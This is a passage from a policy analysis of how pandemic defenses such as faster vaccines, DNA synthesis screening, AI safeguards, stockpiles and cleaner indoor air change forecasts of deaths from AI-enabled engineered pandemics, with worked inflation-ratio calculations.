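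Vaccines and restrictions therefore reinforce each other, unlike the two defenses in the earlier toy case. A forecaster who estimates their effects separately and multiplies the results will underestimate their combined effect. Barnsley and colleagues' 57% depends on the restrictions that countries used in 2020 and 2021, so it doesn't apply to an epidemic that people can't or won't slow down.

Even with those restrictions, more than six million people would have died in the first two years. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist at LSHTM who did not work on the study, concludes that countries also need better ways to control an outbreak before vaccines arrive.

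### Tests and treatments

Tests can help with that control if they come early enough. Automated laboratory tests for COVID-19 were available 64 days after WHO's declaration, but WHO did not approve a rapid test, which gives a result on the spot, until day 236. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the most common frontline test detected the older Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo, which delayed the isolation of patients, according to *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) by IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the mission. By day 100, WHO had listed three suitable tests for emergency use.

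Treatments can come quickly if an existing drug works. On day 138 of the COVID-19 emergency, a British trial reported that dexamethasone, a cheap and widely available steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. Hospitals could start using it without waiting for a new factory. New drugs take longer, although Kim and colleagues report that developers of several COVID-19 antibody treatments cut the time to reach clinical trials by at least 75%. These developers could draw on production methods from more than 100 approved antibody drugs.

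In the Bundibugyo outbreak, a trial of an antibody and the antiviral drug remdesivir enrolled its 200th patient within 14 weeks. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) reports that this made it the fastest randomized trial of Ebola treatments so far. If either drug works, it will reduce deaths among patients, but it may do little to slow the spread of the virus.

### Would it work against an engineered pathogen?

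CEPI's biosecurity director says in Collin-Lefebvre's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* that CEPI intends the mission to cover deliberate attacks as well as natural outbreaks and accidents. Kim and colleagues, who work at CEPI, think a vaccine in 100 days is most realistic for a pathogen that closely resembles one for which a vaccine has already been tested for safety and dose. They estimate at least 150 to 180 days for a pathogen that is related but less well studied, and at least 200 to 230 days for one unrelated to any pathogen on WHO's priority and prototype lists.

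Bundibugyo fits the middle case fairly well, and it still had no authorized vaccine at day 180. The estimates are minimums based on the slowest steps in current practice, so real responses will probably take longer.

The additional months matter even if restrictions slow the virus. With a doubling time of 20 days, infections multiply 32-fold in 100 days, about 300-fold in 165 days and about 1,700-fold in 215 days. An engineered pathogen that spread more easily than COVID-19 would be harder to slow to that rate. Efficacy trials might produce results sooner because more participants would catch it, but far more people outside the trials would catch it too.

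A higher death rate has mixed effects. In its 2022 study, CEPI expects regulators to rely on early signs of an immune response only in very grave emergencies, so a deadlier disease would make the fastest route to approval more likely. People might also follow restrictions more closely. However, workers might be too sick or too afraid to keep factories and clinics running, and each infection before the vaccine arrived would be more likely to kill.

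An existing vaccine may not work even against a natural relative of the virus it targets. In the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, WHO's advisers initially decided against prioritizing Ervebo, the vaccine for Zaire virus. In July they recommended an efficacy trial, after new data suggested it might protect against Bundibugyo. An engineered pathogen could pose the same problem, in which case the ten-day response in Rwanda would be a poor guide. A new vaccine may not be possible for years, if at all. Researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for four decades without producing one that works well.

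If an attacker released a pathogen from a well-studied family, the prototype vaccine approach might work as well as it would in a natural outbreak. A pathogen's origin matters less than whether developers have a closely matched prototype and whether other measures can slow its spread.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that faster vaccines would cut deaths by 40% if three conditions held: the system worked as planned in 2030, the pathogen belonged to a family with a tested prototype, and restrictions slowed its spread enough. If a forecaster puts the chance of all three at one in four and counts no benefit otherwise, expected deaths fall by 10%, and the inflation ratio from vaccines alone is about 1.1.

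## Are public health defenses improving or eroding?

Meeting the 100-day goal in 2030 would require laboratories, trial sites and factories that governments fund even in years without a pandemic. Many governments have been cutting this funding, so the assumption that defenses in 2030 will match those of 2026 may not be pessimistic.

The most detailed evidence comes from the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the fifth annual review by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS). The secretariat concluded that the 100-day target "is not yet achievable in many areas".

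### The scorecard

The review includes a scorecard of research on 13 pathogens, which IPPS chose to cover the virus families that WHO considers priorities. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* describes the research system as reactive and reliant on US money. The latest funding figures are for fiscal year 2024:

| Research funding | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Down 18%, to $1.5 billion |
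| Other priority pathogens | Down 29% |
| Platform technologies | Up 21% |
| Vaccine platforms alone | Up 30% |

Part of the 29% drop is an artifact. The largest fall outside COVID-19, $60 million for chikungunya, followed a one-year spike and partly reflects a change in who answered the funding survey. Three pathogens received more money than in 2023, but funding for all three had been cut sharply the year before.

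For a forecast about engineered pathogens, the rise in platform funding may matter more than the falls in other funding, because a platform could help against a new pathogen even where a vaccine for one known disease may be useless. So in 2024, funding rose for at least one of the most important defenses against engineered pathogens.

Vaccine and treatment candidates advanced slowly. Most were in phase 1, the small early trials that mainly test safety. Excluding candidates for COVID-19 and for two pathogens new to the scorecard, only one moved from phase 2 to phase 3, which usually tests whether a product works. The number of candidates also fell, but IPPS had begun removing those with no activity for three years, many of which had probably stalled long before.

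Treatments are the weakest area. They had the steepest funding cuts, and almost none are in late-stage trials except those for diseases with recent outbreaks. Hospitals would rely on treatments for months if a vaccine were late or impossible.

The US government supplied at least 86% of the research money for seven of the 13 pathogens and was the largest funder for ten, so forecasting these defenses partly requires forecasting US politics.

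IPPS both promotes and tracks the mission, so it has some reason to emphasize what is missing. But the funding figures record what funders paid out, which makes them more reliable than pledges. Forecasters may soon lose these figures, because IPPS is due to close in March 2027 and nobody has yet settled who will continue the scorecard.

### Cuts in 2025 and after

The scorecard's funding data stop before the largest cuts. In August 2025 BARDA, the US agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs, ended 22 mRNA research projects. The government valued them at $500 million, but IPPS thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid, so actual spending may have fallen by less. The United States also closed Project NextGen, which supported better COVID-19 vaccines, and a group of research centers looking for new antiviral drugs. Some of the growth in platform funding may already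 have reversed.

Other cuts affected the people who would respond to an outbreak. The US health department announced in March 2025 that it would shrink from 82,000 to 62,000 employees, but it later rehired some of those it dismissed. The government also dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had promised CEPI $150 million over three years for vaccine development.

European governments have not made up the difference. The UK plans to reduce foreign aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by April 2027, its lowest level since 1999, and to spend the savings on defense. France and Germany have announced cuts to global health research.

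Several people who commented on the review blamed money and politics rather than science. Jimmy Rosen, who runs the antiviral developer READDI, called preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem" in IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). Antiviral developers would gain from more funding, and the claim is too simple, since an efficacy trial takes months on any budget. The distinction is still useful for forecasting, because by 2030 scientists may know how to make a vaccine much faster but the factory meant to produce it may have closed.

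### What remains when funding stops

A cut in research funding doesn't immediately make a country less able to fight an outbreak. How quickly the damage appears depends on the defense:

| Defense | What happens without new money |
|---|---|
| Published research | It remains available |
| Approved vaccines and drugs | Doctors can use them as long as someone still makes them |
| Candidates in development | Work stalls and the teams break up |
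| Stockpiled masks and drugs | They expire over several years |
| Trained staff and trial sites | People take other jobs, often within a year or two |
| Surveillance | Testing stops almost at once |

If research funding falls by 30%, knowledge still grows, only more slowly, so holding that part of the defenses fixed is still pessimistic. Surveillance and staffing can shrink, because a program that loses 30% of its yearly budget may have to close sites or lay people off that year. Holding these defenses at their 2026 level means assuming that someone reverses the cuts already under way or at least stops new ones.

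### New money and an unfinished treaty

However, CEPI (2026) reports that Ethiopia, Norway and the UK pledged $240 million in September 2026 for its work from 2027 to 2031, about a tenth of the $2.5 billion it is seeking. The pledges average $48 million a year over those five years, while funding for COVID-19 research alone fell by $318 million in 2024.

Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, says the United States intends to release $600 million for it. Congress had already approved the money for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so releasing it would restore support that had been in doubt. Most of Gavi's work is routine childhood vaccination, which helps keep clinics and supply chains running but is not mainly a defense against new pathogens.

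The UK has put £78 million into the response to the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026) also reports that the UK supports a World Bank plan to let countries borrow or draw funds for vaccines and treatments as soon as warning signs appear. Faster emergency money would help, but it can't buy trained staff or a tested prototype vaccine at short notice.

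Africa's capacity has grown despite the cuts. Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning system, and ten manufacturers in six countries have some capacity to make vaccines. Rwanda has built the 100-day goal into its national plan for 2026 to 2040. IPPS judges that these gains don't offset the global decline in funding.

On May 20, 2025, WHO's member states also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO describes as legally binding. But countries can't ratify it until they finish an annex under which they would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fairer access to the resulting tests, treatments and vaccines.

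Negotiators were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026. They missed that date, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and who would oversee the system.

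Easier sample sharing could prevent delays like the one that slowed work on a Bundibugyo vaccine. But even if the annex passes in 2027, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and the United States withdrew from the talks in 2025. A forecast for 2030 should include at most a small benefit from the agreement.

### The response in Congo

The Ebola epidemic directly shows response capacity after the cuts. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases by December 2. WHO had counted 5,794 cases by August 26, so the total rose by an average of about 69 a day. New cases per day have been fairly steady since September, so health workers seem to have stopped the epidemic from accelerating but have not made it shrink.

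Incomplete contact tracing is one reason the outbreak continues. Responders try to check on everyone who has been near a patient so that they can isolate those who fall ill. For eight weeks, they reached between 79% and 84% of these contacts each week, against a target of 95%, so they missed roughly three to four times as many as the target allows.

Protective gear was already running out in June, and dozens of health workers had caught the virus, according to Reuters' *No Boots, Masks Running Out* (2026). Infected health workers can pass the virus to patients, and their absence leaves fewer staff to treat everyone else.

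It is harder to say how much of this the cuts caused. Reuters mentions US funding cuts and the end of USAID. *‘We Live With Fear’* (Maxmen, 2026) puts more weight on travel bans and fighting that blocked deliveries of tests and equipment. Experts quoted in *Did Trump’s policies open the path for Ebola outbreak?* (Mathis, 2026) think the cuts made the outbreak harder to detect. The opinion article *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic* (Gambino and Nabunya, 2026) blames the cuts but also lists the lack of a vaccine, poor health care and armed conflict.

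An Ebola epidemic in the same part of Congo from 2018 to 2020 also took place amid fighting and ended at about 3,500 cases. Responders then had far more US help, but they also had an effective vaccine, because a different virus caused that epidemic. The comparison can't separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of lacking a vaccine. It does show that response capacity in a given place can be worse in 2026 than it was eight years earlier, despite better science.

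### Masks and stockpiles

Rich countries have had shortages too. US officials estimated in early 2020 that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion respirator masks, but the national stockpile held only about 12 million usable ones. The government had handed out roughly 85 million during the 2009 influenza pandemic and replaced few of them.

By January 2022 the stockpile held more than 750 million, of which the White House gave away 400 million to the public. Many respirators have a shelf life of about five years, so those bought in 2021 are reaching their expiry dates now. Without regular purchases, a stockpile that looks large in 2026 could be mostly out of date by 2030. (Expired masks may still filter well, but the straps and seals can fail.)

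Masks are useful against almost any airborne pathogen, even before it has been identified, so they could protect people in the months before a vaccine arrives. But they need to be stockpiled in advance, because factories can't meet a worldwide surge in demand within weeks.

### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light also work when no one has identified the pathogen. In the oldest form of germicidal light, wall lamps shine across the upper part of a room and kill microbes as the air circulates. A newer form, far-UVC, uses a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so lamps could shine on occupied areas. Researchers are still studying its long-term safety and the ozone it produces.

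In the best results, ultraviolet light cut infections roughly fourfold, the same factor that Buterin attributed to better air. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells and colleagues compared classrooms with and without ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia. About 13% of susceptible children caught measles in the classrooms with lamps, compared with 54% in those without. In a hospital in Lima, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs, and reported in 2009 that ultraviolet light cut the share infected from 35% to 9.5%.

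These experiments measured infection mainly where the equipment was running. Researchers who tried lamps in other schools in the 1940s found much less benefit, possibly because the children shared buses. In the main analysis of a trial in Australian care homes, Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found about 9% fewer respiratory infections with the lamps, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A second analysis found a clearer reduction of about 12%. Residents mixed with staff and visitors in many places, not all of which the lamps covered.

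The gap between a fourfold cut and 12% suggests that coverage may matter more than the lamps. The relevant number for a pandemic forecast is the share of a country's shared indoor air that is treated, which is still small. In 2023 the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, but it is binding only where a government or building owner adopts it.

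Cleaner air is technically possible well before 2030 but unlikely to be common by then. Few governments have paid to install the equipment. Once installed, it needs only electricity and maintenance, so it should survive budget cuts better than a surveillance program.

### An AI pandemic in an exercise

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative used a fictional pandemic to test leaders' views on prevention and governance. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which brought together 14 senior figures from government, industry and research at the Munich Security Conference. In the scenario, an extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that kills about 60 million people within 13 months of its detection.

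Participants agreed that existing security arrangements could not handle AI-enabled biological threats. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and bodies such as WHO lacked the necessary technical expertise and speed. No official international forum existed where governments could assess the risks together or agree on what should trigger action. The group saw the need for one but had little interest in a new formal regime, so it is unclear who would create it.

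The exercise is weaker evidence about the response. Its designers wrote the ventilator shortages into the story, and participants mostly discussed how to prevent the misuse of AI. They did not have to decide who should close a border or who should receive the first vaccines.

The model behind the death toll also holds defenses nearly fixed. Measures such as masks and distancing cut transmission by 40% from day 30 and never become stronger, even as millions die. Each infected person still infects about 1.4 others, so the virus keeps spreading. A further cut of about a third would have shrunk the epidemic. Vaccination begins on day 400, even though AI speeds up vaccine development in the story.

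In the story, cases rise from 363,000 to 857 million in a year, doubling about every 33 days on average. If vaccination had begun 100 days sooner, only about an eighth as many people would have been infected when it started. The death toll therefore depends heavily on the assumption of a slow response, which suits an exercise meant to provoke discussion but would be a problem in a forecast.

Hospital capacity matters much less in this scenario. In the model, the Americas have about 21 ventilators per 100,000 people and South-East Asia has about two, for a world total of roughly 658,000. One in ten infected people needs a ventilator, and each patient who gets one uses it for 28 days. The world's ventilators could therefore treat at most 8.6 million people in a year, while about 86 million need them. Even doubling the number would leave most of these patients without one. Extra hospital capacity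 would save a larger share of patients if other measures had already slowed the outbreak.

### Panic and neglect

Governments tend to spend heavily on preparedness after a crisis and lose interest as memories fade, a pattern people who work on pandemics call the cycle of panic and neglect. The US mask stockpile fell after 2009, then grew about sixtyfold in the two years after COVID-19 appeared. IPPS finds that research funding for mpox also rose and fell with outbreaks. Research funding for H5N1 bird flu was only about $50 million in 2024, similar to coronavirus funding before COVID-19, even though H5N1 had spread to US dairy cattle.

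The cycle matters for forecasts because nobody knows in which year an attack might come. Suppose, using invented numbers, that response capacity reaches 100 in 2021, then falls 10% a year until another crisis restores it after 20 years. Capacity is 59 in 2026 and 39 in 2030. The average over the cycle is 44, and an attack in a random year would usually meet weaker defenses than those of 2026.

Suppose also that full capacity would prevent half of the deaths from an epidemic, and that lower capacity prevents proportionally fewer. An epidemic that would kill 100,000 people with no response would then kill about 70,500 in 2026 and 80,600 in 2030. The inflation ratio is about 0.87, so the static forecast is too low.

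In reality, some of the capacity built during each crisis remains afterward. CEPI grew out of the West African Ebola epidemic, and COVID-19 left behind mRNA vaccines, better sequencing and far more wastewater monitoring. Some of these will last even if budgets shrink. In the invented example, however, new technology would have to prevent about an eighth of the remaining deaths by 2030 just to offset the lost capacity.

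## How much does the assumption inflate projected harm?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the inflation ratio for AI-enabled pandemics. Righetti's scenarios project deaths with defenses held fixed, but give no matching figure for defenses that change as expected. The ratios calculated here are therefore illustrations that combine numbers from studies with other aims.

The closest published comparison is in cybersecurity. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws as a queue. Flaws join when they appear or someone discovers them, and leave when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. In the paper's numerical experiments, defenders who kept adjusting their effort suffered up to 55% fewer successful exploits than defenders with a static strategy. An analyst who wrongly assumed the static strategy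 would therefore overstate exploits by a factor of up to 2.2. But the comparison measures how well defenders allocate their effort, not how much their tools improve, and it provides little evidence about vaccines or hospitals.

Yun and colleagues also find that successful exploits can increase even when AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 flaws appear each year and attackers exploit 10 of them before defenders can patch them. If AI triples the number of flaws and the speed of both sides, attackers still exploit one in ten, but that is now 30 of 300. If defenders had stayed at their old speed, attackers would have exploited one in four, or 75. A forecast that assumed fixed defenses would therefore predict 2.5 times the actual number of exploits, even though that number had itself tripled.

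### Total risk and added risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert estimated that AI safeguards and mandatory synthesis screening would lower the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an inflation ratio of about 3.1.

An analyst might instead compare only the risk that AI adds. The experts' baseline was 0.3%, so AI added 0.95 percentage points without the two measures and 0.1 points with them, a ratio of 9.5.

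The two ratios differ because the measures remove nearly all of the risk that AI adds but leave the 0.3% baseline, so total risk falls by a smaller factor. A government deciding how much to spend on pandemic preparedness needs the total risk, for which the ratio is 3.1. The ratio for added risk, 9.5, is more relevant to a company or regulator judging how much danger a new AI model would add.

The 9.5 is also much less reliable, because it depends on a small difference between two rounded medians. If the 0.4% were really 0.35%, the ratio for added risk would be 19, and if it were 0.45%, the ratio would be 6.3. The ratio for total risk would be 3.6 and 2.8 in those two cases. The ratio for added risk also depends on the baseline. After forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey learned that AI had not helped novices in the laboratory trial, their median fell to 0.2%. With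 that baseline and the other two figures unchanged, the ratio would be about 5.

Screening would probably stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the baseline could fall too. If the measures lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would account for 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4%, and the ratio for added risk would again be about 5.

When defenses act mainly on the risk that AI adds, the ratio for total risk depends on how large that added risk is. Suppose defenses remove 90% of the added risk and none of the 0.3% baseline. The ratio is then 1.6 if AI adds 0.2 percentage points and 6.6 if it adds 5. Attackers' abilities therefore don't cancel out of the ratio, and someone who expects AI to add more risk should also expect the static-defense assumption to inflate the forecast more.

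Vaccines don't raise this problem to the same extent, because they can reduce deaths whether or not the attacker used AI. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that vaccines on the 100-day schedule would have prevented 57% of COVID-19 deaths. That would have left 43%, so the ratio of deaths without the faster schedule to deaths with it is about 2.3.

### Both defenses in Righetti's scenario

Righetti's first AI scenario gives 14,000 expected deaths a year. If AI safeguards and screening leave 32% of that harm, and faster vaccines leave 43% of the rest, the calculation is:

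14,000 × 0.32 × 0.43 ≈ 1,900

In this optimistic case, assuming static defenses inflates projected harm by a factor of about 7. Better defenses would bring projected deaths slightly below the 2,000 a year that Righetti estimates for present attackers, offsetting all the harm added by AI.

That assumes both defenses fully arrive. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the safeguards and screening have a 50% chance of arriving and the faster vaccines have an independent 30% chance.

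| What arrives | Chance | Deaths a year | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15% | 1,900 | 300 |
| Safeguards and screening only | 35% | 4,500 | 1,600 |
| Faster vaccines only | 15% | 6,000 | 900 |
| Neither | 35% | 14,000 | 4,900 |
| **Average** | | **7,700** | |

The inflation ratio falls to 1.8. Nearly two thirds of the remaining deaths come from the case in which neither defense arrives, so even if each defense prevented every death when it arrived, the average would still be 4,900 deaths and the ratio 2.9. An analyst refining this estimate should therefore study whether governments and companies will adopt the defenses before studying exactly how well they work.

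Analysts also need to average the deaths across the four cases before calculating the ratio. The separate ratios are 7.3, 3.1, 2.3 and 1, and their weighted average is 2.9, which is too high because the cases with the largest ratios have the fewest deaths.

(Righetti's 14,000 is a median, so the 7,700 is only a rough guide to the long-run average, which would be higher. The ratio would still be 1.8 if each defense reduced deaths by the same proportion throughout Righetti's range.)

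The 50% chance looks generous, because the experts assumed closed weights and screening laws, and neither was in place in late 2026. The vaccine estimate is generous too, since its baseline is the speed of the 2020 vaccine effort. With a 25% chance of the safeguards and screening and a 10% chance of the faster vaccines, expected deaths are about 11,000 and the ratio is 1.3.

Defenses could also get worse. If neither improvement arrives and cuts to health services raise deaths per epidemic by 20%, expected deaths are 16,800 a year and the ratio is 0.83, so the static forecast understates the harm. If those cuts happened whenever neither improvement arrived, the average in the table would rise to about 8,600 deaths a year and the ratio would be 1.6.

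### The effect of delay

These calculations cover a single year in which the defenses either exist or don't. A ten-year forecast also includes the years before the defenses arrive.

Suppose the risk of an epidemic is 1% a year with defenses held fixed, which adds up to 10% over ten years. (The chance of at least one epidemic is slightly lower, about 9.6%, because more than one could occur.) Now suppose that AI safeguards and screening take effect after year four and cut the yearly risk to 0.32%. The total falls to 5.9%, with 4% from the first four years and 1.9% from the last six. The inflation ratio for the decade is 1.7, although the fixed-defense forecast is 3.1 times too high for each year after the fourth.

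Stronger defenses would not raise the ratio for the decade by much unless they also arrived sooner:

| Years before defenses take effect | Risk then falls to 32% | Risk then falls to 10% | Risk then falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

After a delay of eight years, a perfect defense and one that removes two thirds of the risk give almost the same ratio. With a four-year delay, the ratio can't exceed 2.5 because 4% of the risk has already accumulated before the defense starts. Moving a two-thirds reduction from year six to year two raises the ratio from 1.4 to 2.2, while making the defense perfect but keeping the six-year delay raises it only to 1.7.

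The ratio also depends on when the risk occurs. If AI makes attackers steadily more capable, more of the danger falls late in the decade, when the defenses are in place. Suppose the yearly risk rises in equal steps from about 0.2% to 1.8%, so that it still adds up to 10%. With the same four-year delay and two-thirds reduction, the total is 4.4% and the ratio is 2.3. If the yearly risk instead fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, the ratio would be about 1.4.

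A delay of four years or more is realistic for screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a brief from the US think tank Institute for Progress, reports that two decades of encouraging voluntary screening have not produced enough coverage. It estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders to reduce risk meaningfully. If that is right, a rule that reached 40% of providers would deliver much less than half the benefit. A forecaster should then date the defense from the year coverage becomes high enough rather than the year a government announces the rule.

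### Problems with combining estimates from different studies

The factor of 0.32 comes from a survey that covered different events than Righetti's model. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about all human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Righetti counts only lone wolf attacks, but includes those that cause as few as 10,000 deaths. If the survey's total includes laboratory accidents or government attacks, these would make the measures look less effective against lone wolves than they are.

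An analyst could apply the survey's result to only the deaths that AI adds. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 12,000 deaths to a baseline of 2,000. The survey implies that the safeguards and screening would remove about 89% of the added deaths, leaving roughly 1,300 of them and 3,300 deaths in total. The ratio for these two measures would be 4.3 instead of 3.1, and with the vaccines included it would be about 10 instead of 7. The survey doesn't show which method is right, because it doesn't separate lone wolves from other causes.

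The factor may also be too optimistic when attackers use specialized biological AI tools. The survey concerned large language models, and according to Bengio and colleagues, safeguards on specialized tools tend to lag behind those on general-purpose models.

The vaccine factor comes from a pandemic that lasted for years while governments restricted contact between people. Righetti's range includes much smaller epidemics. If one of those ended within a few months, a vaccine that arrived after 100 days might prevent only a small share of its deaths.

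#### Counting a defense twice

One reviewer of Righetti's model wanted to be careful not to "double-dip", since the factors multiply. Defenses could also be counted twice. If a reviewer had already lowered an estimate from 10,000 deaths to 8,000 because biosecurity was improving, dividing the 8,000 by 1.8 would give about 4,400, while dividing the original 10,000 would give about 5,600.

Righetti's 14,000 has the opposite problem, because it leaves out AI models' existing refusals, which a true static-defense forecast would include. If existing safeguards already prevent a fifth of the harm, the forecast with today's defenses is 11,200, and the ratio when both improvements fully arrive is 5.8 instead of 7.3. The difference reflects protection that already exists rather than future progress.

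#### Defenses that fail together

The four-case table assumes that the chance of getting faster vaccines is the same whether or not governments adopt screening. In practice, a government that neglects one may neglect the other. If the faster vaccines arrive only when the safeguards and screening do too, and the overall chances stay at 30% and 50%, the chance that neither arrives rises from 35% to 50% and expected deaths rise to about 8,500. Even with this strong connection, the ratio falls only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.7.

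A tendency for the defenses to fail against the same attackers could matter more. Attackers who get past screening are probably more capable than average, so they may also be more likely to cause an outbreak against which vaccines work poorly. If vaccines prevented only 20% of the deaths from those attacks instead of 57%, the ratio with both defenses in place would be 3.9 instead of 7.3.

Risk models often leave out such connections. Anterola and colleagues say their cyberattack model ignores correlation between stages. Righetti adjusts for correlation between laboratory and operational success, but not between getting past screening and causing a deadlier epidemic.

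Attackers may also adapt, making a defense less effective. In the ten-year example, if the yearly risk rose back from 0.32% to 0.5% for the last three years, the ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

#### The worst outbreaks

Expected deaths depend heavily on rare, very large epidemics. When Righetti compared sources on epidemic size, most gave averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered those averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

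In a simple example from Righetti's guide for reviewers, an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is about 1.05 million deaths (the guide gives 1.4 million, which doesn't match its own figures), and the worst tenth of cases accounts for 96% of it.

Suppose faster vaccines prevent 57% of the deaths in the two smaller epidemics but only 20% in the largest, perhaps because the virus spreads too quickly. The inflation ratio is then 2.3 in nine epidemics out of ten, but less than 1.3 for expected deaths, because nearly all of those deaths come from the largest epidemic, where vaccines help least.

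Vaccines may help most in the largest epidemics. Small outbreaks may end before a vaccine is ready, while a pandemic that lasts for years leaves time to use one. If vaccines did nothing in the two smaller cases and prevented 57% of deaths in the largest, the ratio for expected deaths would be 2.2. An analyst therefore needs to know how vaccines would perform in the worst pandemics, which an average over all past outbreaks can't show. COVID-19 is more useful evidence because it was so large, but an engineered virus might spread faster or kill a higher share of those it infected.

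### How the ratio compares with the other uncertainty

Righetti's 90% range for the scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, so the top is about 250 times the bottom. Among the six reviewers who were subject-matter experts, the median range was wider, from 500 to 550,000 deaths, a factor of 1,100.

An inflation ratio of 1.8 is small compared with those ranges. Dividing Righetti's range by 1.8 gives roughly 660 to 167,000 deaths, which overlaps with most of the original range. Even a ratio of 7 is much smaller than the disagreement about how many people would attempt an attack and how large an epidemic would be.

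The assumption still matters because it pushes every estimate that uses it in the same direction, so adding more forecasters who share it won't average out the error. People can also base decisions on the central figure despite the wide range.

For example, Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, so the 12,000 deaths that AI adds come to roughly $100 billion a year. Righetti compares this with the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. If the added deaths fell by the same factor of 1.8, there would be about 6,600 a year, worth about $57 billion. The scenario would no longer reach $100 billion, but it would still meet the framework's other criterion, death or grave injury to thousands of people.

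OpenAI couldn't reasonably use the lower figure to decide that it needs no further safeguards, because that figure partly assumes them.

### Reporting both figures

A forecaster can avoid most of this confusion by publishing two projections side by side, one with fixed defenses and one with expected changes. With the illustrative numbers above, the forecaster could write: "If AI reaches the stated capabilities, expected deaths are 14,000 a year with the defenses in the original model and 7,700 with expected improvements. The second figure is based on a 50% chance of effective AI safeguards and mandatory screening, and a 30% chance of vaccines within 100 days."

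*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining scenarios with numerical estimates of AI risk, also begins with scenarios that assume attackers succeed. Analysts then consider a mitigation and recalculate the expected loss. This shows how much the mitigation would reduce the loss, but readers also need to know how likely it is that anyone will carry it out.

The forecaster should also give a date for the defenses behind each factor. In Righetti's model, the dates differ considerably:

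| Factor | Defenses behind the present estimate | What a 2030 forecast would need |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | AI models that don't refuse dangerous requests | Safeguards expected in 2030, and how capable open models will be |
| Operational success | Police and suppliers in past cases, with mostly voluntary screening | Screening rules in force and how many suppliers follow them |
| Chance of take-off | Quarantines and other responses similar to past ones | Expected speed of detection and response |
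| Deaths | Responses to past epidemics, some of them centuries ago | Expected vaccine speed, hospital capacity and stockpiles |

Giving each factor a date also makes a forecast easier to update, because an analyst can revise one estimate without changing the others. The analyst could raise the chance of universal screening if Congress passed a law requiring it, or lower the chance of faster vaccines if a government closed a vaccine program. The Federation of American Scientists reports that gaps in evaluations and data make it hard to set credible baselines and track how risk changes. Dates won't fill those gaps, but they would let later readers tell whether a lower forecast reflects better defenses or only a different starting point.

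Forecasters should also state the period their estimate covers. With a four-year delay, the example above has an inflation ratio of 1 for the first four years, 1.7 for the whole decade and 3.1 for the decade's final year. All three are correct, so a ratio quoted without its period could mislead readers as much as the original forecast did.
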